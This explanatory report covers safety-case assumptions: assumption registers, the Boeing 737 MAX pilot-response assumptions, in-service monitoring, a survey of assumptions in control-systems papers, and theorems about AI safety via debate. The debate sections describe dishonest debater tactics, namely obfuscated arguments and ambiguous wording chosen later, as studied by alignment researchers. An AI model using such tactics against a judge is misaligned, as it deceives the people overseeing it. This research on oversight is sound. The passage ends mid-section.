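The seL4 list contains the assumptions that have to be true, but not who should check each one or how. Engineers who build aircraft and military equipment often keep an assumption register, which lists each assumption with an owner, a way to check it and a status. But an assumption can stay on record for years without anyone testing it properly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after pilots did not respond to a fault in the way Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment.

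### What a register records

A typical register has five fields. The example below is for method R's warehouse robot, whose gearbox limits the wheels to 143 turns a minute. Its top speed is 1.5 m/s with wheels 200 mm across and about 1.65 m/s with wheels 220 mm across.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The drive wheels are at most 200 mm in diameter |
| Affected hazard | The robot exceeds 1.5 m/s and hits a worker |
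| Owner | Maintenance manager |
| Validation method | Measure the wheels after every replacement and once a month |
| Status | Open: nobody has measured the wheels from the new supplier |

An engineer adds an entry when an argument depends on a claim that has no evidence yet, and the entry's owner then tries to close it. Evidence may turn the assumption into a supported claim, or a redesign may make it unnecessary. If neither is possible, someone with authority can accept the assumption, perhaps with a limit on how people use the machine. The owner of the wheel entry can never close it permanently, because a mechanic may fit different wheels next year. The owner has to keep measuring and reopen the entry whenever the supplier changes.

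Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, represents a safety argument as a diagram. Rectangles contain claims, circles contain evidence, and arrows connect each claim to whatever supports it. An assumption is an oval marked A, attached to the claim or reasoning step that needs it. The GSN standard defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, so engineers who find evidence for one redraw it as a claim with the evidence underneath. The diagram shows which parts of the argument depend on an assumption, but the basic symbol has no place for the assumption's owner or status.

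The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains the GSN standard, also publishes general advice in *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021). The guidance calls for assumptions that readers can trace to their source. It allows an assertion without evidence only if its truth is self-evident to people who work in the field.

The engineering body SAE International recommends in ARP4754, its guidelines for developing civil aircraft, that developers state their assumptions explicitly, justify them with data and pass them on to everyone affected. Passing them on matters because one team's assumption often creates work for another. For example, if designers assume that pilots will follow a certain procedure, airlines have to train pilots in it.

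### Approving assumptions and removing caveats

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) expects a safety case to rest on several assumptions early in a project, when trial results are not yet available. If evidence can't replace an assumption, people with direct knowledge of the subject should review and agree to it before the safety case report comes up for review. A separate Master Data and Assumptions List makes this easier because the project can issue and update it earlier.

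Agreement is weaker than a test, though. The same guidance ranks arguments by how well they support a conclusion. It puts arguments that deduce the conclusion from the evidence first, those that extrapolate from the evidence second, and those that depend on expert judgement last.

When a project has to pass a milestone before all the safety information is available, the responsible official may approve the system with caveats, which can limit how people use it. A new helicopter, for instance, might begin its trials with a ban on night flying. The ministry asks officials to consider how to tell users about each caveat, how to enforce it, and whether several caveats together could make the system less safe. The project also has to plan how to remove the caveats through reviews and the normal approval process.

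Removing caveats is the existing practice closest to fvncc's proposal. While night flying is banned, the helicopter's safety argument rests on the assumption that nobody flies it at night. Once trials have shown that night flying is safe, this assumption can be dropped, and the safety claim covers more flights. The assumption set has become logically weaker, and an approval records when and why. But counting caveats would be as unreliable as counting assumptions, since "no night flying" and "no flying" each count as one caveat.

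### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, is high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When a sensor showed that the angle of attack was too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading was still high. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

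Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Certification guidance sorts failures into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Boeing classed this failure as major in normal flight, meaning it would be rare and might increase the crew's workload or make the plane harder to control.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the basis for this choice in September 2019. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

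- pilots will readily recognise the movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure;
- this will take no exceptional skill or strength;
- pilots will immediately relieve the force on the control column by re-trimming, which means resetting the stabiliser, or by changing the plane's configuration or flight conditions;
- pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

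Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

The NTSB does not say how many seconds "immediately" meant. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, Boeing expected pilots to respond within three seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the figure as four seconds. The reports may be counting from different moments, since KNKT describes guidance that allows at least one second to recognise a failure and three more to react.

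Under that guidance, for most phases of flight, recovery should not begin until at least three seconds after the pilot recognises the failure. A plane that passes such a test can tolerate a three-second delay, but the test does not show that pilots always respond within three seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The panel also noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

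The hazard class also determined how closely Boeing had to examine the design. Manufacturers have to work out which combinations of faults could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure, and what would follow if each part broke. Boeing did not have to do this analysis for a major failure. KNKT points out that it could have identified the danger of depending on one sensor. The assumption about pilots therefore helped to excuse Boeing from the work most likely to show what would happen if that assumption was false.

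### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested its assumptions in a flight simulator, but under easier conditions than a real fault would create. The tests moved the stabiliser directly, at the speed and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this movement. In flight, that fault would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

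The stabiliser movement simulated in the tests was also too small. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed and 2.5 degrees at low speed. The NTSB notes that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, and that its classification did not change. But KNKT found that the simulator tests had only ever covered the 0.6-degree limit.

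Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. They judged this no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would re-trim each time, but repeated activation would itself make that assumption less reliable.

Boeing also had a simulator result that should have made it doubt its assumption about pilot reaction time. In November 2012 an engineer described runs in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn, which tightens steadily. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic". The result showed that even a professional test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time, though it did not directly refute the "major" class because the manoeuvre was more demanding than normal flight. The engineer asked colleagues whether they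 should class the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise it quickly enough.

Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but has found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The programme's former chief project engineer told the committee's staff that he learned of the result only while preparing for their interview in 2020.

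Other employees raised related concerns. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. At a meeting in June 2016, engineers decided that this needed no redesign, partly because the fault would also set off other alarms, such as the stick shaker. The NTSB later concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots.

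Boeing had written down its assumptions about pilots, and the FAA had accepted them, whereas nobody had written down the premise behind the Wi-Fi failure in the previous section. A register would have had an entry for Boeing's assumptions, but the entry would have helped only if its validation method had reproduced the whole failure, including the alarms, and if a result like the ten-second response had reopened it. Boeing's specialists seem to have thought the pilots' response was self-evident. The company told the committee that its specialists had decided against a redesign "based on their collective expertise". Boeing also assumed, without writing it down, that pilots would have only one problem to deal with at a time.

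### Three flights

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem. They cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, trimmed the plane by hand and landed safely in Jakarta.

The next day a different crew took off in the same plane. When MCAS first acted, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds, or eight seconds the second time. MCAS later acted more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, while the guidance allows up to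 75 for short periods. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The three-second figure was therefore about right for the first pull on the column but wrong for the re-trimming, which the safety assessment also depended on. A register entry reading "pilots respond within three seconds" would have been too vague to test, because it does not specify which response.

In November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to cut power to the stabiliser motor and leave it off. Safety still depended on pilots recognising the fault and following the procedure.

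Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS movement. After the second, the crew discussed the cut-out switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the nose was still trimmed too far down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the motor appears to have regained power. MCAS acted once more and the plane dived, killing all 157 people on board.

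### Recommendations, redesign and new law

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first was to require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA require the same for every other type of airliner it had certified, and notify foreign regulators. The wider review was necessary because the same assumption may appear in many safety assessments, so when there is evidence against it in one, the others should be reopened.

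In two further recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then to write those methods into its rules. The NTSB noted that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry had called for better ways to validate assumptions about human responses. The last two recommendations were for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

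The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or European authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. The report recommended re-examining the standards for pilot response times. It also advised designers to remove or reduce hazards through the design itself and to rely less on pilots. It warned that complying with every regulation does not guarantee safety, because no set of rules can cover every way complex systems interact.

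Boeing followed this advice in the redesign. The FAA's (2021) summary of its review before the plane returned to service lists the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors, does not act if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. The safety argument now depends much less on how pilots respond, so Boeing has partly discharged the assumption as well as tested it. The FAA allowed the plane to fly again in November 2020, after requiring simulator training for pilots.

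A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times. The act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical functions without a pilot's command. When the FAA revised its main rule on system safety assessments in August 2024, most of the changes concerned a different problem, faults that go unnoticed until a second fault occurs.

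### Monitoring assumptions in service

The UK Ministry of Defence asks people to challenge a safety case throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute" it. If new evidence undermines an argument, the project may need to make repairs or even take the system out of service. This works only if the evidence reaches someone who knows about the assumption behind the argument. After the Lion Air flight of 28 October, the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the stick shaker or the cut-out switches. He also filed a safety report, but he filed it outside office hours, and the airline's safety department did not process it until the following day.

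UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles and similar products first published in 2020, makes this kind of monitoring more systematic. It calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each linked to a claim in the safety case. For example, a safety case for driverless taxis might assume that the taxis fail to detect at most one pedestrian per million encounters. The operator can test this by re-examining recordings with slower, more accurate software and counting the misses. Fifteen misses in three million encounters would be strong evidence that the assumption is false, even if no taxi had hit anyone.

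Indicators can also help expose hidden assumptions. If near misses become common while every indicator for the listed assumptions stays within its threshold, the argument probably depends on an assumption that isn't on the list.

For the 737 MAX, an indicator could have tracked how long crews take to recognise a runaway stabiliser. It would have recorded 220 seconds for the first Lion Air flight, compared with the few seconds that Boeing assumed. But such faults are rare, so the indicator would have had no data until one had occurred in flight. Responses to rare faults have to be tested in simulators, with ordinary airline pilots and every alarm that the fault would cause.

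System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can help engineers decide what to put on the list. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, work out when giving it, not giving it, mistiming it or stopping it at the wrong moment would be dangerous.
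4. Find out how each dangerous command could come about.

For MCAS, one dangerous command is to push the nose down when the angle of attack is not high. In the fourth step, analysts would ask what could make the software issue this command, which would lead them to the angle-of-attack sensor. They would also ask what the pilots would see and hear at that moment, and so would consider the alarms that Boeing's tests left out. STPA can also find cases in which every component works as designed but the combination is unsafe.

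Leveson also proposes recording the assumptions behind the analysis and using them to identify warning signs. For each assumption, engineers can try to keep it true, prepare for its failure, and decide in advance which events should trigger a new check. An airline that changes its pilot training, for example, would have to recheck every assumption about how pilots respond.

### Whether registers prevent accidents

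No study appears to have compared accident rates with and without assumption registers, and one would be hard to carry out. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the worldwide rate at about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, so a difference between two groups of aircraft would take a long time to detect. Manufacturers that document their assumptions also do much else to prevent accidents, and nobody has separated the effects. The case for registers therefore depends on individual accidents in which checking an assumption would probably have helped.

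Listing hazards also does little if nobody acts on the list. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of its listed hazards open. The people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork, because the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years and they already assumed it was safe.

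## A count of the assumptions in 104 papers on control systems

An assumption register covers one aircraft or weapon system, but fvncc's table would cover a whole field of research. The closest equivalent is Li and colleagues' November 2025 survey of cyber-physical systems. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and recorded 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. The survey exposed some likely gaps in what researchers state, but it can't show whether the field's assumptions became weaker over that period.

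### How the survey worked

Of the 104 papers, 43 are about verification, 36 about control, and 25 about runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a machine while it operates. Li and colleagues coded the papers by hand, which means that they attached labels to passages, in three steps:

1. They copied out each guarantee, the assumptions behind it, and anything the paper said about what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as the word "assume".
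2. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as sensing, timing or human behaviour, and kept revising the tags until new passages fitted them.
3. They grouped the tags into four categories. To check consistency, they coded a sample of 10–20% twice and settled the disagreements.

An assumption can have more than one tag. For example, a deadline for a car's vision software gets both the timing and perception tags. The 423 assumptions have 637 tags in total, and the percentages below are shares of tags.

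| Category | Share of tags | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The mathematical description of the machine, how well it fits the real one, and the properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, people, faults, and tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Physics, what the motors can do, starting states and timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing and perception |

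About 54 tags are for sensing and perception, so at most 13% of the assumptions concern what the machine can measure or recognise.

### What researchers rarely state

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them, so Li and colleagues expected many safety guarantees to depend on stated assumptions about perception. They found fewer, and concluded that many analyses rely on good sensors without stating that assumption. A 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay is an exception. Its safety guarantee holds if at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements go missing, which an engineer can check against a sensor's log.

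Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, though many modern control systems contain a network. Researchers who stated one typically assumed a property such as a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Most researchers treated the network like any other mathematical function and said nothing specific about it.

Both findings are weaker than they look. The tag for system abstraction (the properties of the chosen mathematical description) accounts for 35.5% of all tags, and Li and colleagues warn that this tag may include assumptions that belonged under sensing, perception or neural networks. They also included only papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favoured modelling and verification, and some authors may have cut assumptions to meet a page limit. The survey does not give the number of systems that contained a neural network, so readers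 cannot calculate how often an assumption about the network was missing.

Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only if the machine starts in a declared set of states. A proof might show, for instance, that a car stays in its lane if it starts within 20 centimetres of the centre. They would prefer guarantees that cover the whole operating range, but some limit is unavoidable because no controller can save a car that starts one metre from a wall at 100 km/h. Starting states would still be a good place to look for progress. If a later method gives the same guarantee from within 40 centimetres, and its other assumptions are the same, then its assumptions are strictly weaker in the logical sense.

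### Writing each assumption as a formula

To find out what a specification language for assumptions would have to express, Li and colleagues tried to write every assumption as a formula and noted which of 21 language features each formula needed. Most formulas needed only basic features, such as names for the machine's components, variables, arithmetic and logic. Temporal logics, which describe the order and timing of events, made up 3.0% of the 2,299 feature uses. Probability, distributions and statistics together made up 14.1%.

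Writing an assumption as a formula forces researchers to choose between meanings that ordinary language can leave ambiguous. Method Q for the warehouse robot relied on the assumption that "sensor error is at most 0.2 m/s". This could mean that the error never exceeds 0.2 m/s, or that it stays within that limit in 99.9% of readings. In the second case, the robot may sometimes break its speed limit. Li and colleagues found that researchers often describe random disturbances with a fixed bound, which leaves readers unable to tell how much risk remains.

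Formulas also let researchers prove that one assumption implies another. The survey did not attempt such proofs, and its published percentages are based only on the assumptions' topics. Method P's limit of 0.1 m/s and method Q's limit of 0.2 m/s would both get the sensing tag, so replacing P's assumption with Q's would not change the percentages.

### A monitor and its calibration data

Li and colleagues illustrate their formula with a safety monitor that Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti tested on six simulated systems (*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, 2021). A neural network uses a machine's recent noisy measurements to predict whether the machine will soon reach an unsafe state. The monitor then returns a set of answers, which may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. This set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

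The guarantee relies on conformal prediction. Suppose the designers know the true outcomes of 99 calibration examples, which they did not use for training.

1. For each example, they subtract from one the likelihood that the network gave to the true outcome. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
2. For a new case, the monitor calculates the score that each possible answer would have if it were true.
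3. It drops an answer if its score would be among the five highest of the 100, counting the 99 calibration scores and the new one.

If the new case arises in the same way as the calibration examples, the score of its true answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. The monitor therefore drops the true answer with probability 5%.

In the notation of Li and colleagues, the model *m* includes the trained network, and the artefacts *x* are the training and calibration examples. The abstract guarantee Ĝ is the 95% figure for new cases that arise in the same way as the calibration examples. The operational guarantee G is the same figure for the real machine *w* in its environment *e*. The assumption A connecting the two is that there is no distribution shift.

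The proof needs a slightly different condition, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the examples and the new case would not change how probable they are. Consecutive measurements from one machine violate it because each depends on the one before. Cairoli and colleagues tested the monitor on such sequences. The calibration and test data came from the same process, so there was no distribution shift, but the theorem did not apply. The answer sets still contained the truth in 93.4% to 95.9% of cases. A table that listed the assumption as "no distribution shift" would have shown it as met, even though the data were not exchangeable.

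Cairoli and colleagues then introduced a real shift by raising the variance of the sensor noise from 0.01 to 0.25 in a simulation of three connected water tanks. The monitor became less accurate and caught fewer of its own errors, but it rejected more of its predictions as unreliable. They suggest using a rise in rejections as a warning that conditions have changed, much like the safety performance indicators in UL 4600.

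In another experiment they deliberately broke the assumption that the training and calibration data match the test data, by adding cases that the monitor found difficult. They lost the theoretical guarantee, but in a simulated neuron the share of answer sets containing the truth rose from 95.1% to 97.2%. A table of assumptions would have included the lost guarantee but not this improvement.

### Unstated and untestable assumptions

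Li and colleagues set out to record implicit as well as explicit assumptions, but each entry in their database has a field for a quotation from the paper. The coders could therefore include an assumption that a passage hinted at, but had nothing to quote for one that the paper never mentioned. The tables still give indirect evidence of these unmentioned assumptions. For example, if a guarantee depends on a camera and the paper states no assumption about perception, a reviewer can ask what the guarantee requires the camera to detect correctly.

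Other hidden assumptions are discovered only when a product fails. In *Modeling and Integrating Physical Environment Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design*, Fu, Guo and colleagues attribute several recent US medical device recalls to implicit assumptions about the physical environment. Recall notices would be a better place to look for such assumptions than research papers.

The survey does not report how many unfalsifiable assumptions it left out. Leaving them out makes sense for studying testable conditions, but it distorts a measure of progress. Suppose a paper assumes that the environment "behaves reasonably", and a later version instead assumes that wind speed stays below 10 m/s. The argument has improved, but the count rises from zero to one. An aviation-style register could avoid this by keeping the vague statement as an open entry until someone makes it testable.

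### Whether another team would get the same count

Li and colleagues do not report how often the coders agreed on the sample they coded twice. *On the Reliability of Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* (Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, 2013) gives reason to expect disagreement. It compares two surveys of research on testing families of related software products, by teams that did not know about each other. One team included 64 papers and the other 45, with 33 in common. Both teams sorted papers into the same six types of research, but they chose the same type for only 11 of the 33 shared papers.

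In ten of the 22 disagreements, one team classified the paper as proposing a solution and the other as testing one. Many papers do both, so neither team was clearly wrong. The tags for assumptions overlap in the same way, and coders must also decide where one assumption ends and the next begins. Wohlin and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which two teams did reach similar findings, but they had started from the same narrow question. A shared codebook would probably help, and Li and colleagues recommend that future surveys publish one with examples of what does and does not fit each tag.

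Software engineers have counted assumptions for longer, and their totals depend heavily on where they looked. *Review and Challenges of Assumptions in Software Development* (2011) named implicit and invalid assumptions as a key reason for software failures. Yang, Liang and Ma (2024), in *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions*, list three earlier counts and add their own count of assumptions in the public records of the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow and Keras.

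| Where researchers looked | Assumptions found |
|---|---|
| Privacy analyses by 122 master's students | 845 |
| A mailing list for developers of Hibernate, a database tool | 832 |
| Code comments in nine deep-learning frameworks | 3,084 |
| Change records and discussions for TensorFlow and Keras | 5,118 |

Of the 3,084 assumptions in code comments, 1,460 were in TensorFlow and only 8 in Keras. But Keras is an interface that runs on top of TensorFlow, so it depends on TensorFlow behaving as expected. In one failure, a program combined TensorFlow 1.3 with Keras 2.2.2, which needed at least TensorFlow 1.5. Keras's count is low mostly because its programmers rarely wrote their assumptions in comments.

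Yang and colleagues call it "rather subjective" whether a statement is an assumption. For the 5,118, they required each sentence to contain "assume", "assumption" or a related word, and to make the assumption rather than just consider making it. They then trained a small language model to sort sentences into stated assumptions, possible ones and others. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, scored 0.89. Software can therefore do much of the work of collecting stated assumptions, but these scores don't measure how well it finds hidden premises, which Yang and colleagues excluded.

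### Looking for change over time

The survey by Li and colleagues covers ten years but does not break its results down by year. Their public database includes each paper's date, so anyone could calculate a trend, but it would be hard to interpret. To make the collection more varied, they left out papers whose contributions resembled those already included, such as extended versions of earlier work. This rule could exclude the later papers in a series that proves the same guarantee from weaker and weaker assumptions. The Hibernate study looked at change over time, but a count of assumptions in a mailing list also depends on how much the developers write.

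Measuring progress would require following one guarantee through successive papers, as with digital signatures, where each step from claw-free pairs to one-way functions is visible. The database could be a starting point, since it links assumptions to guarantees and includes the attempted formulas. Li and colleagues also invite additions through an anonymous online form, *Collecting Papers on Assumptions and Guarantees in Cyber-Physical Systems*, which requires only a paper's title, assumptions and guarantees. The form has no field for whether anyone has since tested, weakened or refuted an assumption, though contributors could put this in the notes.

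At the end of the survey, Li and colleagues ask researchers to say whether a guarantee depends on the starting state, specify what it requires of sensors and perception, describe the relevant properties of any neural network, and report uncertainty in a standard form. For starting states and sensors, they also ask researchers to report how the results change as the assumption is loosened or tightened. That would give readers a curve showing, for example, how much of the guarantee remains at each level of sensor noise, and later papers could try to improve on it.

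The standard form for uncertainty separates two sources of chance:

Pr_D[Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the collection of data beforehand and Ω is what happens in operation. For the monitor with 99 calibration examples, the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have collected. Even if every example is independent, about one set in 40 would produce a monitor whose answers include the truth less than 90% of the time. In the standard form, α is 0.10 and δ is about 0.025. A designer who has collected only one calibration set can't tell from the 95% figure alone how likely that set is to be one of the bad ones.

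## AI safety via debate: what successive theorems assume

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, under rules that should make honesty the winning strategy. Since 2018, researchers have published a series of theorems about when honesty wins. They state the assumptions behind each theorem and seek much the same guarantee, so the assumptions can be compared from one theorem to the next, which was not possible in the survey of control systems.

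### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so the judge doesn't have to think of either point in advance.

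Debate depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it.

The theorem in "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with an efficient algorithm. If both debaters play optimally, debate gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. For example, suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob names that half, Alice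 splits it again, and after 400 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

Bob has to know which half is wrong, but the fastest known method of counting primes exactly would take about 2²⁰⁰ steps here, which no computer could finish. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play optimally and that the judge gets the final check right. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

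### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported on trials in which people played the debaters and the judge. The trials exposed several dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous word early on and choosing its meaning later. The researchers changed the rules to stop most of these tactics. For AI debaters, the remedy for ambiguity is cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since.

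They found no remedy for one tactic. A dishonest debater supports a wrong answer with many independent claims, each of which has about a 50% chance of being true. With ten such claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where it is.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but identifying the false one in every round would amount to factoring the number. Cryptographers rely on factoring being hard, and the same difficulty keeps the honest debater from exposing the lie.

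This trick would be easy to spot, but Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and saw no way to tell these from honest ones. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can also be long. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. By the sum-of-doubts rule, a 1% doubt about each of 30 claims adds up to 30%.

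The 2018 theorem explicitly assumed unlimited computing power, and Geoffrey Irving and others had already pointed out that optimal play might be intractable. Applying the theorem to real systems required a further, hidden assumption that a debater that knows an argument is wrong can also find the mistake. People hoped that real debaters, though limited, would represent problems cleverly enough to do this. The random oracle has a similar role in cryptography, as an assumption that is false for every real system but that people hope is harmless.

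The theorem still holds, but Barnes and Christiano concluded that it guarantees much less for real debaters. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a proof short enough for an efficient checker to read in full, so debate adds little.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If an AI system drafts a long contract, for example, a human expert reads only the disputed passage. The honest debater needs little more time than it takes to work through the argument once, and it wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

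In exchange, the guarantee covers fewer problems, because Alice must be able to write an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. The theorem doesn't cover a system that recognises a promising experiment from long experience but cannot spell out its reasons.

The 2023 paper also models the judge more realistically. People asked the same question may give different answers, so the main version of the theorem treats each human judgement as a probability. This requires a new assumption, a limit K on how sensitive the final answer is to these probabilities. If each probability shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K times that amount.

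Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is. The contract always passes if experts are certain to approve each clause, but it passes only about 37% of the time if they approve each with probability 99.9%. A 0.1 percentage point change in each approval probability therefore changes the contract's chance of passing by 63 points, so K is over 600. The number of human judgements in a debate grows with K², so having an expert read all 1,000 clauses would take fewer judgements.

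The number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can be large even when K is small. For K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. A version of the proof checked in Lean uses different constants and guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so the organisers would have to repeat the debate to get a more reliable verdict.

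The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are a sound standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

The original game avoided writing out a full argument, which can be impractically long, by following a single line of dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returned to that approach but gave Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and Alice scores points in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about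 its direction.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number has no prime factors. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims of each that it doesn't contain the smallest factor. Bob knows that one of them does, but not which, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. For simplicity, suppose the judge can check whichever claim Alice picks. If she says that 90% is too low for that claim, she gains 0.1 points if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If she doesn't know where the factor is either, the claim she picks is true nine times out of ten, so she gains nothing on average by challenging Bob's estimate, even though he hasn't found the false claim.

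If Alice is honest, the danger is the opposite, that Bob will express slight, unjustified doubt about each of many true subclaims. Her argument therefore has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cannot greatly change the conclusion's probability.

For example, suppose Alice argues that a drug works and cites five trials that support her. Bob says that each trial has a 10% chance of being wrong. If her argument needs all five trials, Bob can claim that no two would ever be wrong together, which makes the chance that her argument fails 50%. If she needs only three of the five, her argument fails only when at least three trials are wrong at once. The five 10% chances still add up to 50%, but each failure now takes at least three wrong trials, so the chance of failure is at most a third of 50%, or about 17%.

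The paper calls the growth factor ρ. Here it is 5 for the argument that needs every trial and 5/3 for the one that needs a majority. If the debate continues through d levels of subclaims, training takes roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. Ignoring constant factors, ten levels would take almost ten million debates for ρ = 5 and about 165 for ρ = 5/3.

The theorem has two parts, with different assumptions:

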